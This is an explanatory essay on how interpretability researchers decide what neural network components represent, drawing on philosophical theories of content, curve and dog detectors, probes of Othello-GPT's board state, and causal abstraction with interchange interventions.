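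On teleological accounts, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets that function from the history that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this idea is attractive because functions come with a standard of success and failure, which theorists in this tradition regard as a matter of descriptive fact. Most of them had evolution in mind, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to evolution to confer functions, since it keeps the weights that reduce the network's errors. During training on ImageNet, the answer "dog" reduced the error for pictures of dogs and increased it for pictures of slippers. Responding to a slipper as if it were a dog therefore counts as a failure on the teleological account, which it could not on the informational account.

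Knowing a neuron's function can still leave more than one candidate for what it represents. Toads have cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects, which helped their ancestors catch flies. Karen Neander holds that the cells represent small, dark, moving objects, while others hold that they represent food. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts cannot resolve this indeterminacy, and proposes a teleological account based on explanation. Nicholas Shea looks for the correlation that most directly explains how a system succeeds at its task. Responding to fluffiness helped the classifier only because most of the fluffy things in its training pictures were dogs, so if a neuron directly promotes the answer "dog", Shea's approach favours the view that it represents dogs rather than fluffiness. For neuron 379, his approach favours curves over clocks,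 because the detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces can all use information about curves, while information about clocks would be of little use to a spiral detector.

Structural accounts base representation on a match between relations inside the system and relations outside it. They suit the curve family well because neurons for neighbouring angles respond to similar pictures, so the family forms a ring, as the angles do. But compass directions and the hours on a clock face also form rings. Even if the ring represents angles, moving every label one place round would preserve the order. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not settle what a state refers to. Structure would help even less with the neuron that responds to slippers, because the example includes no family of related neurons for it.

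### Who decides that it is an airplane?

Räz argues that the methods researchers use face the same difficulty. One such method, from Bau, Zhu and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), compares the activations of individual units with a list of visual concepts. They found a unit for airplanes in a network that had only learned to recognise scenes, such as airfields and hangars.

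To assign a concept to a unit, a program compares the part of each image where the unit is most active with the parts that belong to objects on a list. Räz objects that the best match may be wrong, because the right concept may not be on the list, and that even if people inspect the images themselves, the same region can fall under several concepts. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz concludes that saying the network has learned "airplane" requires human interpretation. Duede similarly holds that a unit's content remains "highly under-determined" even when the unit correlates with something definite.

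The match can be poor. Its score is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. If each region has 100 pixels and they share only 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.04. Freiesleben points out that an earlier study by Bau and colleagues accepted any score above 0.04, and matched as many as 37 units in one network to "airplane". Freiesleben holds that a part represents a concept only if it is active for examples of the concept and plays the concept's role in the network's predictions. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That does not follow, because each unit might make up for the loss of another, but nobody has yet shown that the 37 units matter.

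Räz suggests combining methods with different weaknesses and using artificial images in which the intermediate concepts have labels too. The curve studies had already done something very similar, so Räz's criticism affects them much less than the "airplane" case.

### Stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) doubts that networks have concepts. A person with a concept can combine it with others and revise it as they learn. Boge proposes that networks instead develop functional concept proxies. Part of a network is a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal role as a concept would in every task in T, but fails to do so in at least one task outside T.

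Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units they had matched to trees, the pictures contained fewer trees, so these units function partly as a concept of trees would. But the network also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. People who understand what a bed is don't associate beds with such smudges, and Boge takes this as a sign that the network had merely learned which patterns of pixels go together.

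I would not put much weight on the smudges, because a few meaningless units do not make the others meaningless. A child who believes there are monsters under beds still has the concept of a bed. Boge's more modest term is still useful, because it lets people say that a neuron detects curves without claiming that the network can think about curves, for instance by working out that a circle has no corners.

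But the disjunction problem applies to proxies too, because a proxy has to stand in for something. As long as the network draws only trees in leaf, the same units serve as a proxy for both "tree" and "leafy shape". The remedy is to widen the range of tasks. For example, asking for a tree in winter might separate the two.

### Does content need a human reader?

Defenders of a teleological account can reply to Räz that a unit can represent something without anyone interpreting it, even if a person may be needed to discover what it represents. They could use a standard like the one in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. Neither the training nor the later layers' use of a unit depends on anyone interpreting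 it afterwards. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers similarly treats use as one source of content, and links it to experiments in which researchers alter a unit and observe what changes.

InceptionV1's dog-head detectors are a good test of this reply. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Other neurons in this circuit respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. Fluffiness does not face left or right, so it can't be all that these neurons represent. Later neurons take input from both pathways, which is some evidence that the network uses them, although Olah and colleagues had not yet tested the circuit by editing its weights. So far the reply works, and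 it rules out fluffiness alone as the concept without relying on anyone's impression of a picture.

The training history is less useful for deciding between "dog's head" and "head shaped like a dog's". If the training photographs contained hardly any toy dogs, detecting either one would have reduced the errors equally, and the later layers would have used them in the same way. The history then favours neither description, and a researcher who writes "dog's head" has simply chosen the more familiar phrase.

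Cammarata and colleagues found a similar case in the layer after their curve detectors. Neuron 406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it detected the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so they preferred to call it a tilted-circle detector, though they admitted that this was a judgement call. The later layers might settle the question if they mainly used the neuron to detect cups and pans, but they might equally use it to detect both upward-facing curves and tilted circles.

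Relying on history also creates a problem. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a person, with no past. Landau and Keren report that on Shea's view the copy's states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as the copy learned from its successes and failures. Suppose someone picked a network's weights at random and happened to get exactly those of InceptionV1. On this view, only the original's neurons would represent curves, at least at first, even though no measurement could distinguish the two networks. Interpretability researchers would therefore need the record of a network's training as well as methods that examine the finished network. The handmade curve detectors pose less of a problem, because Shea allows design as a source of function.

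Training still involves people, since someone decided which photographs to label "dog" and those labels set the standard of success. The reply shows that content need not depend on whoever interprets the network later. But it usually leaves a few candidates for what that content is, and a person still has to choose the words to describe it.

### Comparing the two detectors

The five questions from the water machine show how much stronger the evidence for curves is.

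| Question | Curve detector (neuron 379) | Car detector |
|---|---|---|
| What is the literal property? | Its activation at each place in an image, and its effect on later neurons | The same |
| What is the mapping? | High activation means a curve at a particular angle; low activation may mean a poor curve or a straight edge | High activation means a car; the meaning of lower values is unclear |
| What fixes it? | Training, the simpler curve detectors that feed it, and the circle and spiral detectors that use it | Training and the window and wheel detectors that feed it; its later use is mixed up with dogs |
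| What would have shown it wrong? | No response to drawn curves, or an equally strong response to sharp angles | No response to an ordinary car, or a strong response to a bicycle below a window |
| Which rival fits as well? | A curve with short lines across it, which the neuron slightly prefers | Wheels below windows, or any vehicle with both |

The researchers ran the tests in the fourth row for curves, and the results could have contradicted their claim. For cars, *Zoom In* relies mainly on the weights. More experiments might supply some of the missing evidence, since anyone with the network could test it on images of buses and bicycles.

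The claim that a neuron represents curves is easier to justify than the claim that one represents cars, partly because a curve is a property of the picture itself. An experimenter can draw as many curves as they like and know that each one is genuine, whereas a drawn car is not a car. Anyone who claims that a neuron represents cars, which the network only encounters as pixels, has to explain why a response to a toy car or a painting of one is a mistake, a problem that largely doesn't arise for curves.

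## Board positions in a network trained on Othello moves: choosing the right vocabulary

Board games have the same advantage as drawn curves, because an experimenter who knows the moves can work out exactly where every piece stands. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this advantage in *Emergent World Representations* by studying Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move but can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

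### The experiment

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "C5, C4", where the letter gives the row and the number the column. The network received each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary item in a vocabulary, with no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games made an illegal top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained a network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

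They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only use weighted sums, were wrong about at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the common worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. Li and colleagues had a partial answer, since non-linear probes on an untrained network still misclassified about 25% of squares. To do better, the probe therefore needed something that training had put into the activations, though this may have been only information from which the probe could compute the board.

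Interventions gave better evidence. Li and colleagues took a partly played game, chose a square with, say, a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the disc as black. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so the rules of Othello determine what the network should now predict. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they judged the network's original predictions against the edited board. Memorised positions cannot explain the results from another 1,000 cases, in which they edited the board into a position that no legal game can reach. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

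The edit had to cover several consecutive layers. After a change at one layer, the next tended to restore the old colour because it still drew on unedited information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that the board may be readable from one layer even when controlling it takes edits at several.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. Their probes classified each square as "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (an opponent's disc) or empty. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% with the old black and white labels to 99.6% with the new ones, slightly above the 98.7% that non-linear probes achieved with the old labels.

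The square E5 shows the difference. It holds a black disc at the start of the game. Suppose Black plays C5 and White replies with C4, which flips the disc on D4 but leaves E5 black.

| Square | After Black's C5, White to move | After White's C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |

A direction that tracked the colour of E5 would give the same reading after both moves, while one that tracked its owner would give different readings. The opposite is true for D4.

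A little algebra explains why the linear probes failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is m × t. Suppose the activations have one direction for m and another for t. A linear probe can then only compute a score of the form

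a·m + b·t + c

for some fixed numbers a, b and c. The disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, and the scores for these two cases average c. It is white when m and t differ, and those two scores also average c. The probe therefore can't give both black cases a higher score than both white ones, whatever numbers it learns. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply m by t, and so recover the colour.

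The rules of Othello give a reason to expect the activations to encode ownership. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. A network that encodes ownership can therefore use one set of rules for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's. These heads are evidence for the new vocabulary that doesn't depend on the probes.

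They could also edit the board more simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Such edits are a weaker test of vocabulary than they seem, because on any given turn, turning a white disc black is the same change as transferring it from one player to the other. This is why Li and colleagues' edits worked even though they thought in terms of colours. An experimenter can distinguish the two vocabularies only by using the same vector on both players' turns. For example, a vector that makes E5 "mine" makes it black on Black's turn and white on White's.

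### What a failed mapping shows

The activations were the same in both studies. Li and colleagues had inferred that the board representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", but their linear probes had shown only that no direction corresponds well to a disc's being black. It would have been a mistake to count this result against the linear representation hypothesis, because the problem was the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", and give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

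Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call a one-to-one change of variables like this a translation. Colour and turn together carry the same information as ownership and turn, so neither vocabulary is more accurate, but some changes are simpler in one than in the other. To pass the turn to the other player while every disc keeps its colour, one changes only the turn variable if discs are labelled by colour, but must also relabel every disc if they are labelled by ownership.

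Sudoku is a more drastic case. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on worked solutions and first looked for the digit in each cell, as a person would. Their linear probes reached at most about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers, and changing the directions these probes found altered the network's top prediction 99% of the time. The two vocabularies are not equivalent here, because a 7 may be present in a cell's row, column and box while the cell itself is empty. The network may therefore also encode the contents of cells in a way that linear probes miss.

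A score of 75% for black and white is lower than a predictor can reach without access to the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a predictor that uses which squares have been played, by whom and when, but does not account for flipped discs. It was correct on about 80% of squares, while Garg's linear probe for black and white reached only 74%. The linear probe for ownership reached 99%, which covers 92% of the gap between that predictor and a perfect score. The activations therefore reflect the flips, though the black-and-white probe gave no evidence of this.

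Someone who tries enough sets of labels will eventually find one that fits by accident. This is less likely to have happened with the ownership labels, because the probes worked on games outside their training data and the edits could still have failed after relabelling.

### A board or many local rules?

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues' best guess was that the network has many independent rules of thumb and no compact algorithm, such as going through the moves in order and flipping discs, as a programmer would. They couldn't rule one out, though. One rule in the first two layers is roughly that if a player has placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards "yours". This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. They also found 610 neurons that detect small sets of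 board patterns. Removing pattern neurons in the middle layers mostly affected the move that those patterns make legal.

This criticizes one idea of how the network computes the board. It does not show that there is no board, since the rule about A4 is a rule for updating squares. Readers who commented on the post by Lin and colleagues added that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and would look like a jumble if they all ran at once. A transformer largely has to run its checks at once, because a game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers and can't use its finished board for one move to work out the board for the next. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two pictures, describing rule-like neurons inside a network that first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

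That two-step account is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state. This happens more often towards the end, when most squares are full and a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still changed the predicted moves as the rules require, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network seems to use both the board state and a simpler rule, which fits the view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with cruder ones inside a single model.

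*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives evidence that the separate directions for each label on each square form a board rather than a list of facts. Its probe uses one vector per square, one vector per label and a shared way of combining them. The probe matched the 99% accuracy of the linear probes with little more than half as many parameters, and the vectors for the squares reflected the board's rows and columns. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that networks trained on several variants of the rules share one board representation, so probes from one game can be used to edit the board in another. This would be unexpected if the networks had learned a separate set of rules for each game.

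Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that good prediction reflects the true underlying structure. They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict gravitational forces. The law that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and changed with each sample of solar systems. For Othello, they assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves leading to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they trained other networks further to predict the board, the predicted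 board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

These results are a serious problem for the view that a network with a board representation will use it for every new task. We can conclude less from them about Li and colleagues' network as it stands, because the test measures how a network learns something new. A network could use an encoded board to choose legal moves and still learn arbitrary labels in some other way. Vafa and colleagues point out that their test, unlike a probe, gives the same result whether one describes the board by colour or by ownership. But the experimenter still has to choose a vocabulary when deciding which positions count as the same. For example, two boards with different discs but identical legal moves could count as the same position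 or as different ones.

"Enough of the board" also seems too weak to describe what Nanda and colleagues read from the network, since their probes covered all 64 squares, including those that make no difference to the next move. But the probes were 99.6% accurate per square, so if errors were independent, they would get every square right on only about 77% of boards.

The training data matter as well. Vafa and colleagues' earlier *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether networks predict the same next moves after different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games did well, and it still produced almost perfect games when forced to take detours. The network trained on championship games failed both tests. Yuan and Søgaard defend a board model in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven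 language models on Othello and found that the models' internal representations closely matched, though that might also happen if all seven had learned the same rules of thumb from the same games. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted a single legal move almost without error, but the error rate rose to about 3–6% for two moves in a row.

Even the network trained on random games follows the rules imperfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. Linear probes could tell legal from illegal moves, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether the network uses that information. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a chess study, suggests a way to connect such failures with the board state that a probe reads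 from the network. An adversary plays legal moves chosen to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. If the network relies on that board state, those moves should also lead it to play illegal moves.

### Answering the five questions

For the network trained on random games, the literal property is the readings along a square's three directions after a given move, together with how changing them affects the predicted moves. The mapping labels the square "mine", "yours" or "empty" according to which reading is highest, and gives no meaning to the size of a reading.

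Training on legal moves and the later layers' use of the readings together fix the mapping. The rules of Othello also give us a standard of error independent of the network, which we lacked for the neuron that responds to dogs and slippers. If the network's rule about A4 marks a disc as "yours" when it is "mine", the network has made a mistake.

The mapping would have failed if the probes had done badly on new games, or if the edits had not changed the predicted moves as the rules require. A linear mapping to black and white did fail on new games, so it was possible for a mapping to fail these tests.

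Garg's comparison rules out one rival mapping, a board without flips. A partial board that is good enough for finding legal moves remains possible late in the game. Another rival is harder to exclude because the network received only lists of moves, and the moves determine the board. A direction could therefore represent that the disc on E5 belongs to the player about to move, or only that the list of moves has a certain complicated property. The two descriptions agree about every possible game, so no probe or edit could provide evidence for one over the other.

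## A network that judges whether two pairs match: using interventions to test the mapping

In the Othello experiments, the rules of the game determined what the network should predict after an edit. Most tasks have no rules for the steps between input and output, but a researcher can write an algorithm that would solve the task and use its steps to work out what an edit should do. Geiger, Harding and Icard explain this method, called causal abstraction, with a task small enough to check by hand.

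In the hierarchical equality task, a participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within one pair is the same as the relation within the other. Two diamonds match two smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same. A diamond and a square match a smile and a frown because the objects within each pair are different. A diamond and a square do not match two smiling faces. Psychologists have used versions of this task since the 1980s to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can pass it, though chimpanzees and two-year-old children need some help with symbols. Some researchers argued that neural networks could never generalise correctly on such tasks.

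An obvious algorithm compares the items in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. A network that gives the right answers might not work this way.

### Algorithms and networks as causal models

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

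B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the two values in each pair differ, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C is 1, meaning that the pairs match. An intervention overrides a mechanism. For example, fixing B₂ at 1 regardless of A₃ and A₄ makes it differ from B₁, so C becomes 0.

A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and weights that supply the mechanisms. Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of a small network by hand. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output, y. ReLU is the function that replaces a negative number with zero. The first hidden layer computes differences:

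h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer and the output combine them:

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means the pairs match, and a positive output means they do not. For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, so the output y is 0, which is correct because the pairs match. The weights are −0.99 rather than −1 so that the sum is slightly above zero when only one pair differs.

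### Swapping in a different second pair

In the proposed mapping, h₃ and h₄ together play the role of B₂, which is 1 if the two members of the second pair are equal and 0 if they are not. An interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching, tests this. The experimenter gives the network one input, the base, but sets some of its neurons to the values they have for another input, the source.

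In one example, the base is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the source is (0, 0, 1, 1). In the source, x₃ and x₄ are equal, so h₃ and h₄ are both 0. Copying these two values into the base run changes the first hidden layer to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second to (1, 0, 1, 0). The weighted sum is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so y is 0.01 and the network classifies the pairs as not matching. This is wrong for the base input, but it is what the algorithm predicts, because C is 0 when B₁ stays at 0 and B₂ is taken from the source.

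One successful swap could be luck, but we can check every swap in this network because the later layers depend on the first hidden layer only through the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, which leaves four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | Second hidden layer | Weighted sum | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | match |
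| different | different | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1.98 | 0 | match |
| different | same | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| same | different | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |

The algorithm gives the same answer in each case, so no swap of either pair's hidden values can make the two disagree.

The general condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model (the algorithm). An intervention i changes L into L_i, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function τ translates values in the network into values in the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. In the example, i sets the inputs to (1, 0, 1, 0) and h₃ and h₄ to 0, while ω(i) sets the algorithm's inputs to the same values and B₂ to 1. One can either change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change and run the algorithm.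 If the results agree for every intervention that ω covers, the pair of translations is an exact transformation.

In a constructive abstraction, τ gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and its own rule for reading them, and the groups do not overlap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proves that any such mapping amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others, and merging values. Here, τ ignores the whole second hidden layer and merges h₃ and h₄. It also merges the hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both count as "different" even though they show which of the two inputs was larger. This mapping discards detail by design, whereas Nguyen and Frigg's interpretation of the water machine had to be one-to-one.

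### Rotating a layer

The handmade network's designers put the two pairs in separate neurons, but training need not produce that separation. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation before grouping the variables. A translation is a one-to-one change of variables, such as replacing black and white with "mine" and "yours". On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network, though which translations to permit is a separate question.

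A rotation is one of the simplest. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate it with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For (1, 1), the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "yes". The other inputs all give smaller sums and the answer "no".

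Suppose a researcher maps h₁ to the first input and h₂ to the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h₁ from the source into the base should make the answer "yes", since both inputs would then count as 1. The base has h₂ = 0.94 and the source has h₁ = 0.60, so the sum after copying is only 1.54. The answer is therefore "no", which shows that the mapping is wrong.

The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when rotated into the original coordinates. The network now outputs "yes", as predicted. Since the network is the same in both tests, the earlier failure was evidence against a particular mapping and not against the algorithm.

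In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find one by distributed alignment search:

1. Train the network on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Write down a candidate algorithm. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
3. Draw many base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the correct output after each swap.
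4. Run the network on a base and a source. Rotate both sets of activations, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the disagreement. Repeat with further inputs, changing only the rotation.

In symbols, if R is the rotation and P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the activations after a swap are

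h_new = R⁻¹(R h_base − P R h_base + P R h_source)

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the network gives the predicted output after 970 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.97. When the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where". The approach can find only algorithms that somebody has thought of, but researchers still use it on language models, for instance in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with an extra group of coordinates for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

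### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of numbers, so the network could not rely on a fixed set of shapes. It answered perfectly on objects that were not in the training data. The correct answers are split evenly between "match" and "no match", so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

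A learned rotation of the first hidden layer, with eight of the sixteen rotated coordinates assigned to each comparison, gave an accuracy of 1.00. A baseline search for the two comparisons in groups of neurons, as in the handmade network, reached at most 0.60 in that layer. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest mapping that assigns whole neurons to variables gave 0.73.

The search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons. The order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary, so the search could have missed a match among scattered ones. A full search soon becomes impractical, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from 32. The 0.73 result partly addresses this gap because its mapping did not require the neurons to be neighbours, but it does not cover every grouping.

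The positive result is firmer. The search for the rotation is unlikely to have overfitted, because a rotation of sixteen coordinates has only 120 adjustable numbers and the search used 640,000 examples. Overfitting would otherwise be a concern, since the accuracies are the best of three runs and were measured on the same examples used to find the rotation.

With the same settings, accuracy was only 0.57 in the second hidden layer and 0.50 in the third. Perhaps the network has combined the two comparisons by then, so that they no longer exist separately.

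Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. This algorithm gives the right answer for every input, so no test of the network's ordinary behaviour could count against it. But when the interventions tested for its one intermediate variable, accuracy stayed near 0.50 in every layer, so the interventions could distinguish two algorithms that behave identically.

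A perfect score can still be misleading, as they found with the language model BERT. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain "not", which reverses the answer. The accuracy in the ninth layer was 1.00.

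Geiger, Wu and colleagues then kept this rotation fixed and searched for a second one inside the coordinates assigned to the relation between the words. Half of those coordinates worked as a variable for the identity of a single word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. They concluded that the supposed representation of the relation was a "data structure" holding two words. Swapping two words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test could not distinguish a representation of the relation from a representation of the two words.

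For the equality network, the same kind of search within the coordinates for the first pair's comparison found no variable for the first object's identity, with an accuracy of 0.50 to 0.51. These coordinates therefore seem to hold the result of the comparison rather than the objects themselves. But this search also considered only rotations, so it could have missed information about the objects stored in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

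### Information, use and error

If h₃ and h₄ play the role of B₂, do they represent the fact that two objects are the same? Geiger, Harding and Icard answer with three criteria that they take from Harding:

- Information: the component carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the component could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

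Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, since different theories will specify them in different ways. Harding also presents them as relative to a particular task.

To measure information, Harding uses the reduction in uncertainty about the property Z that comes from knowing the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains. If all sixteen inputs to the handmade network are equally likely, the second pair is the same half the time, so the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing h₃ and h₄ removes all of it, but so does knowing x₃ and x₄, and few people would say that the raw inputs already represent sameness. Harding suggests using only probes that plausibly stand in for how later parts of the network could read the information, such as small linear probes. A linear probe can read sameness from h₃ + h₄, which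 is 0 when the pair is the same and 1 when it differs. No weighted sum of x₃ and x₄ separates the two cases, just as no linear probe could work out a disc's colour in Othello from its owner and whose turn it is.

To show that the network uses the information, an experimenter can remove it and see whether performance suffers. Setting h₃ and h₄ to 0 for every input makes the network respond as if the two members of the second pair were always identical. It then answers correctly only for the eight inputs where they are identical, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. In general, a deletion might also damage other information in the same activations, so Harding requires the experimenter to leave everything else unchanged as far as possible.

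The hidden values can also misrepresent the pair. If all four inputs are 1 and an experimenter sets h₃ to 1, the network processes the pair as if its two objects were different and wrongly outputs that the pairs do not match.

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion because neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains behaviour by itself. Yetman also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its own tests of belief. The criterion does seem to add little when an experimenter can force the error, since any successful swap puts some component into a state that is wrong for the current input. Errors the network makes on its own are harder to identify.

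The handmade network makes what looks like such an error if its inputs are not limited to 0 and 1, a case that Geiger, Harding and Icard do not discuss. For (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "match". But the second hidden layer is (0.999, 0, 1, 0.001), y is about 0.008, and the network answers "no match", treating 0.001 and 0 as the same. This answer is correct, however, under another description that fits the network perfectly, which is that it answers "no match" whenever the smaller of the two differences is less than 1/199 of the larger.

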